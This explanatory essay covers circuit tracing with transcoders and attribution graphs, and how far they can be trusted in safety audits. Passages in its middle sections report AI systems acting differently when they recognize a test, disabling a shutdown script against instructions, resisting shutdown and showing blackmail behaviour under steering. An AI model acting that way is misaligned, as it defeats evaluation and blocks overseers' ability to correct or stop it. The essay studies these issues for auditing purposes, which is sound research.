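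$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second layer adds them up:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

So $i$ is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the activations perfectly. The second-layer PLT read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original model's second layer does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features at all. Eight features in its first layer worked as a lookup table, reading $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ and writing the correct values for both layers.

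There are no other valid inputs on which to catch the difference, but a single intervention reveals it. Take the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and set $e$ to zero after the first layer has run:

| | Original network | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| $e, f, g, h$ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| $i$ | 1 | 1 |
| $i$ after $e$ is set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the original, the sum falls from 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 to 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. In the CLT, the first-layer features have already written 1 to $i$, and no later feature reads $e$.

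This shortcut can survive a much wider test than 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues note that a single layer could compute the function with only four features, one for each input on which the answer is true. The feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) could be

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

and the other three would reverse the signs of one or both pairs. Some algebra shows that these four features together give exactly the same $i$ as the original for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two part only outside that range. On (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), for example, the original has $e = 2$ and returns 1, while the lookup table returns 0. Someone could test millions of points inside the range and find no disagreement.

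Causal abstraction allows an explanation to leave out steps. One way to do this is marginalization, which Geiger and colleagues define as dropping a variable and connecting its causes directly to its effects. The statement that $i$ is 1 when both pairs differ leaves out $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, but it correctly describes how the 16 inputs determine the output. The CLT's circuit, however, includes these four intermediate values and wrongly shows them as by-products that have no influence on $i$.

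An auditor who only wants to know which inputs lead to an output can use the shortened account. The error matters if the auditor wants to know whether the network recognized a prompt as a test and behaved differently because of it. That question is about an intermediate value, and the CLT's circuit would lead the auditor to the wrong answer.

### Why training rewards depth collapse

If the CLT had copied the original's two steps on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), it would have needed three active features, one each for $e$, $g$ and $i$. A lookup table needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favors the lookup table.

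The penalty also rises only slightly when a feature writes to an additional layer, because it depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors concatenated. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to its own layer, and its activation and the constant $c$ are both 1. Its penalty is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a later layer, the combined length is $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty rises by 0.13 to $\tanh(1.41) \approx 0.89$. A separate feature in the later layer would add 0.76. When both options reconstruct the activations equally well, training therefore favours having the early feature write to both layers.

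This discount lets a CLT merge duplicate features, but Lange and colleagues point out that the training objective rewards merging two different steps just as much.

The number of features a lookup table needs limits the shortcut. The toy network has two pairs of inputs and four combinations that make the answer true. A version with ten pairs would have 1,024 such combinations, though the original network's design would need only 21 neurons. The penalty wouldn't discourage the bigger table, because it applies only to active features and only one would be active at a time. But the CLT would need all 1,024 features and enough training examples to learn them. Depth collapse therefore seems most likely where a few cases account for most of the data, as with well-known facts and fixed phrases. Lange and colleagues concede that lookup tables may be impractical for much of what a real language model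 does.

### Signs of collapse in real language models

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a real language model in this detail, so the evidence from real models is indirect, and Lange and colleagues call theirs preliminary. They first trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, using 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the number in the PLTs stayed about the same from layer to layer. Both kinds of transcoder had the same training data and roughly the same average number of active features, so the activations alone don't explain the difference.

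The reduced penalty for writing to several layers may not be the whole cause. Another researcher tried penalizing each layer separately in CLTs for a Qwen 3 model and informally reported little change in how activity was spread.

The second sign comes from the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, for which Lange and colleagues computed attribution graphs with an existing CLT and existing PLTs. They measured how much of the positive contribution to the model's top prediction came from features up to each layer. This share grew roughly evenly with depth for the PLTs, whereas nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers for the CLT. The researchers give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another, but the difference between the CLT and the PLTs is too large for that to matter much.

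Either depth collapse or a CLT that works as intended would produce this pattern. If a concept appears in the first layer and later layers only strengthen it, a good CLT attributes the whole effect to an early feature. The two sets of transcoders also came from different groups, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

More specific evidence comes from the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 predicts "sell" with near certainty. The PLT trace shows two groups of late-layer features contributing to this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs.

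The second group of features isn't specific to the licence. The researchers generated 20 other prompts with lists of verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Suppressing the features on the licence text made Gemma 2 predict "selling" instead of "sell". On a licence the researchers had made up, the same intervention shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

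Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these verb features in the CLT's trace. The features that promote "sell" connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identified single tokens or were active almost everywhere. Someone who read only the CLT trace would conclude that Gemma 2 had memorized the passage and looked it up. The PLT trace suggests that the model relied heavily on general grammar and used a little memorization to pick the exact word. The difference matters for an audit because a general mechanism should still work when the wording changes, while a memorized response should fail.

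The suppression experiment shows that the verb features correspond to something that influences Gemma 2's output, but it is weaker evidence of how the network computes it. The features sit in late layers and promote words directly, so suppressing them would probably change the verb form whatever earlier steps led to them. One of the researchers also said that CLTs do poorly on memorized sequences, which should be the easiest to collapse, and that the group couldn't yet explain why.

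In the Copenhagen analogy, the CLT cut the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3, and some of that shortening is harmless. When one Copenhagen feature activates another, it only amplifies the same concept, so merging the two loses nothing an auditor needs. But a Copenhagen feature activating a Denmark feature is a real step, because the concepts differ, and the CLT trace omits it. Ameisen and colleagues did not establish whether the original network also takes that step.

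### Which trace is wrong

Both the licence case and the Copenhagen case use the PLT trace as the standard for judging the CLT, but the error may be in the PLT trace. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma 2 may really look up the licence text and that the steps in between may be artifacts of the PLTs.

PLTs could plausibly make this mistake, because they need separate features at every layer even where several layers jointly do one job. Longer traces are also more fragile, since, as Ameisen and colleagues note, a trace breaks wherever a PLT lacks a feature in a chain of amplification. And Olah's memorizing transcoder was a single-layer one. If a CLT and PLTs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, which is useful for an auditor to know before relying on either.

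To find out whether the later layer only strengthens what the earlier one computed or reads an intermediate result and turns it into something new, researchers have to go back to the original network. Lange and colleagues propose cutting the connection between the two layers. The behaviour should survive in the first case and break down in the second. This was easy in their toy network because each value had its own direction in the residual stream. In a real model, many concepts share directions, so it is much harder to block one without disturbing others.

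### Whether faithfulness means more than generalization

In an online discussion of the XOR network, one reader said that unfaithfulness mattered only where it led circuits to predict the wrong behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the original network differ, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1.

One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. A circuit from one would be a false account of how the other works, even though their outputs always match.

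If an auditor only wants to forecast behaviour, a replacement model that forecast correctly on every input would be good enough, but nobody can check every input. The four-feature lookup table matches the original everywhere between −1 and 1, so a tester who stayed within that range would have no warning of what happens at 1.5. Knowing that the two mechanisms differ would give the tester a reason to look further.

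Auditors also use circuits to decide how to change a network. Suppose someone wanted to stop the XOR network from returning 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1). Removing $e$ from the original network would work, but the CLT predicts that it would have no effect. This error in predicting the effect of an intervention would remain even if the two models gave the same output on every possible input. A developer who wants to remove a hidden objective by switching off features or retraining the model depends on predictions about the effects of such changes.

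A harder problem for the strict view is that its argument also applies to its own tests. Researchers can try only a limited number of interventions, and two networks that respond alike to all of them may respond differently to the next. If agreement on tested inputs can't support a safety claim on its own, neither can agreement on tested interventions.

Interventions are still much stronger evidence. The CLT matched the original XOR network on all 16 inputs, but setting one value to zero was enough to distinguish them. A language model, however, has too many internal states for anyone to try more than a small fraction of the possible changes, so a researcher who accepts the strict standard still has to choose which changes to test.

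## The view that replacement models supply hypotheses to test

An attribution graph can guide that choice. On the Dallas prompt, the graph highlighted the Texas features, which suggested that swapping them should change the answer. On the pragmatic view, an auditor should use a replacement model only to generate hypotheses like this one, then test them on the original network.

Ameisen and colleagues treat their replacement model as a source of hypotheses to test, because it "may use different mechanisms from the underlying model". Across prompts, the effects of perturbing features mostly agreed qualitatively with their graphs.

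### Useful without full understanding

Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team defend a broader version of this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely but was disappointed with the progress. They now judge a method by whether it helps with a proxy task, a concrete task on today's models that stands in for a later safety problem.

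The DeepMind team wrote that "we do not need to achieve deep understanding to do impactful work", and their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had uncovered behaviour that the tests missed, although they understood very little of what was going on inside the model.

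The example doesn't fit circuit tracing perfectly, because it didn't involve a replacement model. Sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, did no better than the steering vector. Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for simple methods in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team found sparse autoencoders most useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Once researchers had a clear question, they did better to build a dataset for it. The team expects the same of transcoders, which suggests that replacement models are most useful early in an audit, before the auditor knows what to look for. The team adds that anyone who already has a trained CLT should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool.

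The team also found reconstruction scores hard to interpret. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how much error remained at a given sparsity. Looking back, they couldn't say what a lower but still non-zero error meant, or how low was low enough. It's hard to name anything an auditor could safely conclude from a CLT with 15% error but not from Haiku's largest CLT, which has 21.7%.

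Partial understanding might be enough if legible structure drives the main features of a network's behaviour. The team guesses that it does, and that a long tail of messy heuristics also affects performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part. This is encouraging for an auditor only if a hidden objective would be in that part too, and the successes so far don't show whether it would be.

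In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Nanda said that "we need a portfolio of different things" to gain confidence that systems are safe. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarized the hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. Taken literally, that would mean missing a concept about one time in five when the model uses it. A method with that miss rate could be quite useful as one of several safeguards, though it would be alarming to rely on it alone.

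*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post replying to the DeepMind team, objects that the approach crowds out understanding. Interpretability takes a lot of effort, and if researchers judge it against less demanding methods on the same task, only the work that beats those methods will survive, whether or not it explains anything. This is a fair worry for auditors, who often want an explanation rather than a better score. The DeepMind team partly addresses it by allowing a proxy task to be a prediction derived from an explanation, such as "intervention X will have effect Y".

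### From a graph to a test

An acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues illustrates the procedure. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then to a feature that promotes "DAG".

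The next step is to write down a prediction that could fail. "Suppressing the Analytics features will make DAG less likely" is a weak prediction, because almost any damage to the network could have that effect. A better one is that swapping the Analytics features for those of a word like "Banking" will make the network write "DBG", because random damage would hardly ever produce that exact result. The answer "Sacramento" was convincing in the Dallas experiment for the same reason.

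The researcher then makes the change in the original network. Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the result easier to compare with the graph, but an auditor who wants to know how the deployed model would behave should also run the test with the attention patterns allowed to change.

The result also needs a control. Suppose that suppressing the Analytics features cuts the probability of "DAG" from 80% to 10%. If suppressing equally active but unrelated features cuts it to 15%, the experiment provides very little evidence about the role of the Analytics features. If suppressing the unrelated features only cuts it to 75%, the evidence is much stronger. Suppressing the Analytics features on prompts where the hypothesis predicts no effect is also a useful check.

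The DeepMind team wants at least one test that doesn't depend on interpretability concepts. If a feature has causal effects and the text that activates it suggests that it represents evaluation awareness, they consider that weak evidence. They prefer a result such as "Steering with this vector made from eval-related prompts increases blackmail behavior", which someone could check without trusting a feature's label. They also suggest finding a minimal change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively, and writing inputs by hand that should fool the model if the explanation is right.

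Even a behavioural result can have a second explanation. The vector that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but says that researchers must check for it. One check would be to subtract the vector in conversations that the model already treats as real. If the subtraction only stops the model from treating a conversation as a test, the model's behaviour should change little there.

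A failed prediction can also mislead. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate. The DeepMind team lists this as a reason interventions don't give clean information. A missing path in the graph is also weak evidence that a word doesn't matter. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

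### Why the origin of a hypothesis doesn't matter

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, connect this way of working to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, which covers how someone arrives at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, which covers the evidence for it. A bad source can supply a true hypothesis, and the source doesn't affect how good a test of that hypothesis is.

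The DeepMind team's study of shutdown resistance is a clear example. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the system would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. If confusion was the cause, a clearer instruction should fix the problem. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

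A chain of thought can misrepresent why a model acted, but that didn't matter here because the evidence came from changing the prompt. The same reasoning applies to the CLT and the Texas step. The Gemini result may not extend to other models. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

The principle holds only if the test provides new evidence. Suppose an auditor tests 40 features that have no real effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$. If the auditor reports only that result, the origin of the hypothesis matters a great deal. Repeating the test on fresh prompts solves most of the problem.

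How researchers found a feature can also affect how much a successful test of it means. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, researchers studying hallucination found sparse-autoencoder features that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or the reverse. The team notes that there are many ways to find a vector that interferes with saying "I don't know", but it found this result more interesting because the search had made no reference to refusing to answer.

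The replacement model also affects how its hypotheses are tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that the features manipulated in the Dallas experiment still belong to the transcoder, even though the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku. The experiment changed Haiku's activations along directions that the transcoder had learned, and people chose the names "Texas" and "California" by looking at the transcoder's features. Haiku may divide up the same information differently. Šekrst and Geld accept that the test is still partly independent of the transcoder, since a transcoder that misrepresented Haiku would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

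Faithfulness still matters on the pragmatic view, but mainly because it saves effort. Following up a replacement model's hypotheses is worth an auditor's time if half of them survive testing, but if only one in fifty does, it would be quicker to start from the chain of thought. Testing also can't make up for hypotheses that an unfaithful replacement model leaves out, because auditors won't know to test them.

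### Where independent checks run out

Šekrst and Geld's main objection concerns natural language autoencoders, another tool for reading a model's internal states. One copy of a language model describes an activation in English, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require the description to be true. The tool's developers at Anthropic therefore advise users to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means.

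Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed". For ordinary behaviour, researchers can verify a hypothesis by steering the model, computing attribution graphs or inspecting the training data. For hidden objectives and strategic deception, researchers know the answer only in model organisms where they planted it, and a production model has no planted answer. A hypothesis without an independent test stays in the context of discovery indefinitely.

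They include attribution graphs in their list of checks, so they didn't direct the objection at replacement models, but it applies there too. An auditor can intervene on a production model as easily as on a model organism, but may not know what the result means. In the Dallas experiment, everyone could recognize the right answer because they knew the capital of California, but a suspected deception has no such agreed answer.

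Šekrst and Geld use evaluation awareness as their example. Anthropic's researchers made prompts more realistic, steered the model towards and away from awareness, and compared tests with real use. The autoencoder's measure of awareness changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way, so the experiments don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

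An auditor may not always need to know whether the state represents a belief or a reaction to formatting. If suppressing it makes a model behave worse on realistic prompts, the earlier test results were too favourable either way. The distinction matters more when the auditor wants to say that the model was deceiving someone.

### What pragmatists can reply

One way to test a hypothesis is to search the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented one such user as Russian. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. Anyone with access to the data can read those examples as evidence, and they came from the development of a production model. But outside auditors rarely have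 that access, and an objective a model learned through rewards may not appear in any document.

Auditors can also turn the hypothesis into a behavioural test, as the DeepMind team did with Gemini. If a graph suggests that a model is trying to please a grader, the auditor can write tasks on which pleasing the grader and helping the user require different answers. This is useful because the hypothesis suggests inputs that auditors might not otherwise try. A model may recognize the test and behave well, as Sonnet 4.5 did, so a good result is less informative than a bad one.

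The remaining reply relies on agreement among unrelated tools. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The autoencoder described the model as using a stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed it.

To see how much agreement between tools can add, suppose 1 in 100 models has a hidden objective, and each of three tools flags 60% of those models and 10% of the others. A model flagged by one tool has about a 6% chance of having a hidden objective. If all three tools flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is about 69%. If the tools always make the same mistakes, it stays at 6%. Two tools that read the same activations may well share some mistakes, so a graph and a training-data search make a better pair than two kinds of transcoder.

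Together, these replies considerably weaken the objection when an auditor has a specific suspicion, but they help much less when the graph contains nothing suspicious to investigate.

### Where the three views part

How much auditors should rely on graphs depends largely on how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. If the predictions were nearly always correct, auditors could trust a new circuit after a few spot checks, and the strict and lenient views would lead to much the same practice. If the predictions were little better than chance, even a pragmatist would have no reason to use the graphs.

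Pragmatists give the most weight to audit results, because they want to know whether people with a replacement model find planted objectives that people with simpler tools miss. People who hold the strict view think such a success shows only that the tool was useful once.

The views differ most on how to treat a clean result. Those who consider close agreement sufficient accept it as evidence of safety. Under the strict view, it counts only if the replacement model would have reproduced a deception circuit. A pragmatist has to rely on the method's track record of finding real flaws. With the invented rates above, a clean result from one tool would lower the chance of a hidden objective from 1% to about 0.4%, but nobody knows the real rates for production models.

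Researchers also disagree about whether a higher standard is attainable. The DeepMind team sees no sign that the approximation error of sparse autoencoders will go away, although larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones miss. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work will eventually succeed. If it does, auditors have good reason to wait for better replacement models before relying on them, but otherwise, insisting on mechanistic faithfulness would mean doing without circuit tracing in audits.

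## How well attribution graphs predict interventions on the original network

An attribution graph implies thousands of predictions. If a path runs from one feature to another, weakening the first should change the second, and stronger paths should produce larger changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions both in case studies and in bulk, and they held up much less well in bulk.

Such tests have to run in the original network. *DifFRACT* points out that the effects of a change made in the local replacement model will always agree with the graph, because the graph describes that model.

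### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

Researchers can switch off a feature in a per-layer transcoder by subtracting its contribution from the output of one MLP. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) contributes to many layers, and subtracting its contribution at each of them while the network runs can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a feature accounts for one unit of some concept in layer 2's MLP output and another in layer 3's, but in the original network layer 3 adds its unit only in response to layer 2's. Removing layer 2's unit then removes layer 3's as well. If the researcher also subtracts a unit at layer 3, that layer's contribution becomes −1 instead of 0.

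Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They run the original network normally and record every MLP output. They then choose a range of layers, say 1 to 5, and subtract the feature's contribution from each of those layers' recorded outputs. During the test they hold those five outputs at the adjusted values and let all later layers run freely.

The drawback is that the MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change. If the change would have affected layer 3, and layer 3 would have passed the effect on to layer 4, the fixed value at layer 4 overwrites some or all of that effect. A range covering the whole network would fix every MLP output and reveal nothing about how the network responds. A very short range leaves most of the feature's contribution in place. No single range measures a feature's full effect.

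Iterative patching is an alternative that lets the features inside the range change in response to the intervention. But the CLT computes their new values, so within the range the method relies on the CLT's description of the network, which it is supposed to test. It also encodes and decodes the activations repeatedly, which compounds the errors. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

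### Ranking features by influence

In the first bulk test, the researchers switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without it. Of the three predictors they compared, a feature's total influence on the output, summed over paths of every length, best predicted how much it mattered. Its direct edge to the output came second and its activation last. So the multi-step paths in a graph contain information about the original network that an auditor would miss by looking only at the most active features.

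The second test measured how features affect each other. Ameisen and colleagues again used 20 prompts. They switched off each feature, patching its own layer and the next two, and recorded how much the features downstream of it changed as a fraction of their original activation. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph averaged 0.72. This correlation compares the ranking of feature pairs by influence with their ranking by measured effect. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

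A value of 0.72 means that, for two randomly chosen pairs of features, the pair with the larger influence in the graph will also show the larger effect about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that influence and effect follow a joint normal distribution. That is accurate enough to justify starting with the strongest paths, but not to accept any of them without a test. Ameisen and colleagues also plotted the pairs for three of their examples and found few with large influence and no effect, or with a large effect and no influence.

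The correlation doesn't show whether an effect went in the predicted direction, because influence has no sign and the researchers took the absolute value of each change. Without a sign, influence can also overstate an effect. If one path raises a feature by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the two cancel in the network, but their influence adds up.

The 0.72 also pools pairs of features that are close together with pairs that are many layers apart. An auditor might claim that an early-layer feature that recognizes a test affects a late-layer feature that changes the answer. The pooled figure doesn't show whether the graph predicts effects over that distance as well as it predicts effects between nearby features.

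### Making the same change in both models

In a third experiment, Ameisen and colleagues tested the effect of distance directly. They made the same change in the original 18-layer model and in its local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. At each layer, they subtracted the activations from a run without the change to isolate its effect, then compared the effects in the two models.

The researchers tried three kinds of change, each at a single token position: perturbing an upstream feature, adding the direction that a feature reads, and adding a random direction. They consider perturbing an upstream feature the most realistic, since the network may hardly use a random direction.

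One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Across layers and kinds of change, the cosine similarity at this distance was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If $u$ is the effect in the original network, $v$ the effect in the local replacement model, and $r$ the length of $v$ divided by the length of $u$, then

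$$\frac{\|v-u\|^2}{\|u\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta$$

With a cosine of 0.8 and equal lengths, this gives 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, the error that Ameisen and colleagues report. So one layer after the intervention, the replacement model predicts an effect of about the right size and in roughly the right direction.

The discrepancies compound over later layers and distort the size of the effect more than its direction. If the cosine similarity stays at 0.8 but the replacement model's effect is twice as large as the original's, the formula gives an error of 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no effect.

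Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes much of the error in magnitude. Suppose a change doubles the length of the residual stream vector at some position. In the original network, the next normalization step divides by twice as much and cancels the growth. The local replacement model still divides by the old number, so its later layers receive a vector twice as long as they should.

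Errors in direction could compound across layers and weaken long-range claims. If the cosine between the replacement model's effect and the original's were multiplied by 0.8 at every layer, which is an assumption and not a measurement, it would be 0.33 after five layers and 0.11 after ten. At 0.33, the part of the original's effect that the replacement model gets right accounts for only about a tenth of the effect's squared length. That is still far better than chance, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine of around 0.02. It might be enough to predict which word becomes more likely, but it wouldn't be enough to predict how a particular feature ten layers later will respond.

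The researchers also repeated the comparison with CLTs of different sizes, and the largest did slightly worse, even though agreement scores improve with size. On this evidence, an auditor who chose the CLT with the best agreement scores would gain no mechanistic faithfulness and might lose a little.

CLTs and PLTs predicted the direction of an intervention's effects about equally well. PLTs had a lower error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest PLTs the errors grew slightly faster over several layers, perhaps because their paths have more steps. CLTs did not do clearly worse than PLTs, which suggests that depth collapse, where a CLT skips steps that the original network takes, as in the XOR example, doesn't dominate the average case. Depth collapse could still affect particular prompts without showing up in an average over many interventions, and the two kinds of transcoder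 may be wrong in different ways.

### Why the case studies look better

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their case studies, in which interventions usually did what the graphs predicted. The discrepancy arises partly because the case studies are a less demanding test of a graph.

With attention frozen, a direct edge is almost certain to pass an intervention test. If an edge runs from feature A to feature B and a researcher removes A's output, B's input drops by about the edge's weight, simply by arithmetic. This result is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the layer where B reads its input.

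Interventions test an attribution graph through their knock-on effects. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Inhibiting A inhibits B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, but whether C and the word then respond depends on MLPs in the original network that the researcher hasn't touched. A report that inhibiting a feature weakened the next feature on its path is therefore little evidence on its own that the graph is accurate.

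Predicting that an intervention will leave something unchanged can be a better test of a graph than predicting a change. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from Jordan's name to basketball and another from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the features on the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

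Most of the case studies also perturb whole supernodes, which are groups of features. A group can have the predicted effect even if some of its features don't. Suppose the graph predicts that six features all lower the target, but four lower it by 1 each and two raise it by 0.5 each. Suppressing all six would still raise the target, as predicted. Testing features one at a time is stricter, and *DifFRACT* does this when it compares predicted influence with effects in the original image generator.

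The measured effect also depends on which layers are patched. Ameisen and colleagues usually reported the patching range with the largest effect, which makes sense because the right range depends on where the feature's influence lies. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so a range that extends past layer 13 will overwrite the responses the experiment is meant to measure. But the largest of several measurements tends to overstate the effect. A fair control must test unrelated features over the same ranges and report their largest effect too.

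Another problem is the strength of the interventions. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its natural value. A multiple of −1 is twice as large a change as switching the feature off, and −5 is six times as large. In the acronym example, suppressing the feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect at −1, and Ameisen and colleagues had to go to −5 to see a clear one. When they add a feature that wasn't active, they often use values well above its usual range.

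They suspect that each intervention captures only part of a mechanism, so producing the whole effect takes extra force. That is plausible, especially where many similar features do the same job. But pushing a feature to −5 shows only that its direction can change the output when pushed hard enough, which may also be true of a direction that contributed almost nothing on this prompt. Switching the feature off shows how much it did contribute, so only that result is direct evidence for an auditor who wants to know what caused a refusal.

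Loose predictions also make it easy to invent explanations after the fact. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had replaced the 6 with a second 9 and added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such number patterns. The coarser prediction did hold, since suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the features that compute the last digit and left those that estimate the size of the sum mostly intact.

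### What other groups have found

Several groups rebuilt the method on open models within months. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint account of the results. The new graphs reproduced many of the original findings. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 first activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". Its graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the smaller model seems to combine the two routes.

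The joint account includes one less obvious mechanism that researchers confirmed by intervention. A reader who sees "Because the suspect changed the file" doesn't yet know whether the clause is complete. The next words could be "he was arrested", or they could be "was discarded", which would make "the file" the start of a new clause. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller found features in a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that track where clauses end, and changing these features made the model continue the sentence differently.

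These replications show that the method works outside Anthropic, but they are mostly single examples. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) comes closer to the bulk tests, although its graphs use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. For 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, it compared the weights of the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph with the changes that followed an intervention. The direction of the change almost always matched the sign of the edge, and did so for 95% of the edges even in the worst graph. The weights also correlated well with the size of the changes, but less well in longer conversations.

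The near-perfect agreement in sign is encouraging because the correlation of 0.72 did not test direction. But the strongest edges are the most likely to be right, and a long path also depends on weaker ones. The decline with conversation length also matters for audits, because an AI agent's transcript can run to far more than six turns. Edge weights come from a linear approximation, and the effects it leaves out have more chances to accumulate in longer conversations.

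*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents a tool that explains circuit traces in plain language, found that intervening on features and paths picked out by a CLT changed the output probability much more than intervening on random ones. This rules out the possibility that intervening on any features or paths would have the same effect. But a CLT could pass this test by identifying important features and still draw the wrong connections between them.

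*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter control. For each labelled group of features, it draws a random group with the same number of features in each layer, from outside all the labelled groups. A difference in effect then can't come from the number of features or their depth. The paper also tests suppressing three groups separately, in pairs and all together, for seven combinations in total. If the effect of suppressing two groups together is about the sum of their separate effects, the groups probably act independently. If not, a diagram that shows them as separate contributions is missing an interaction.

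None of these controls addresses Šekrst and Geld's objection that the features being changed belong to the transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) partly addresses it by repeating one of the *Biology* paper's case studies with the model's own MLP neurons instead of learned features, and getting similar results. This supports the finding more than a second transcoder would, because two analyses that divide the network so differently are unlikely to share the same artifact.

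Researchers can also check a graph against a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna et al. had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons compare the two years. For any starting year, these neurons promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

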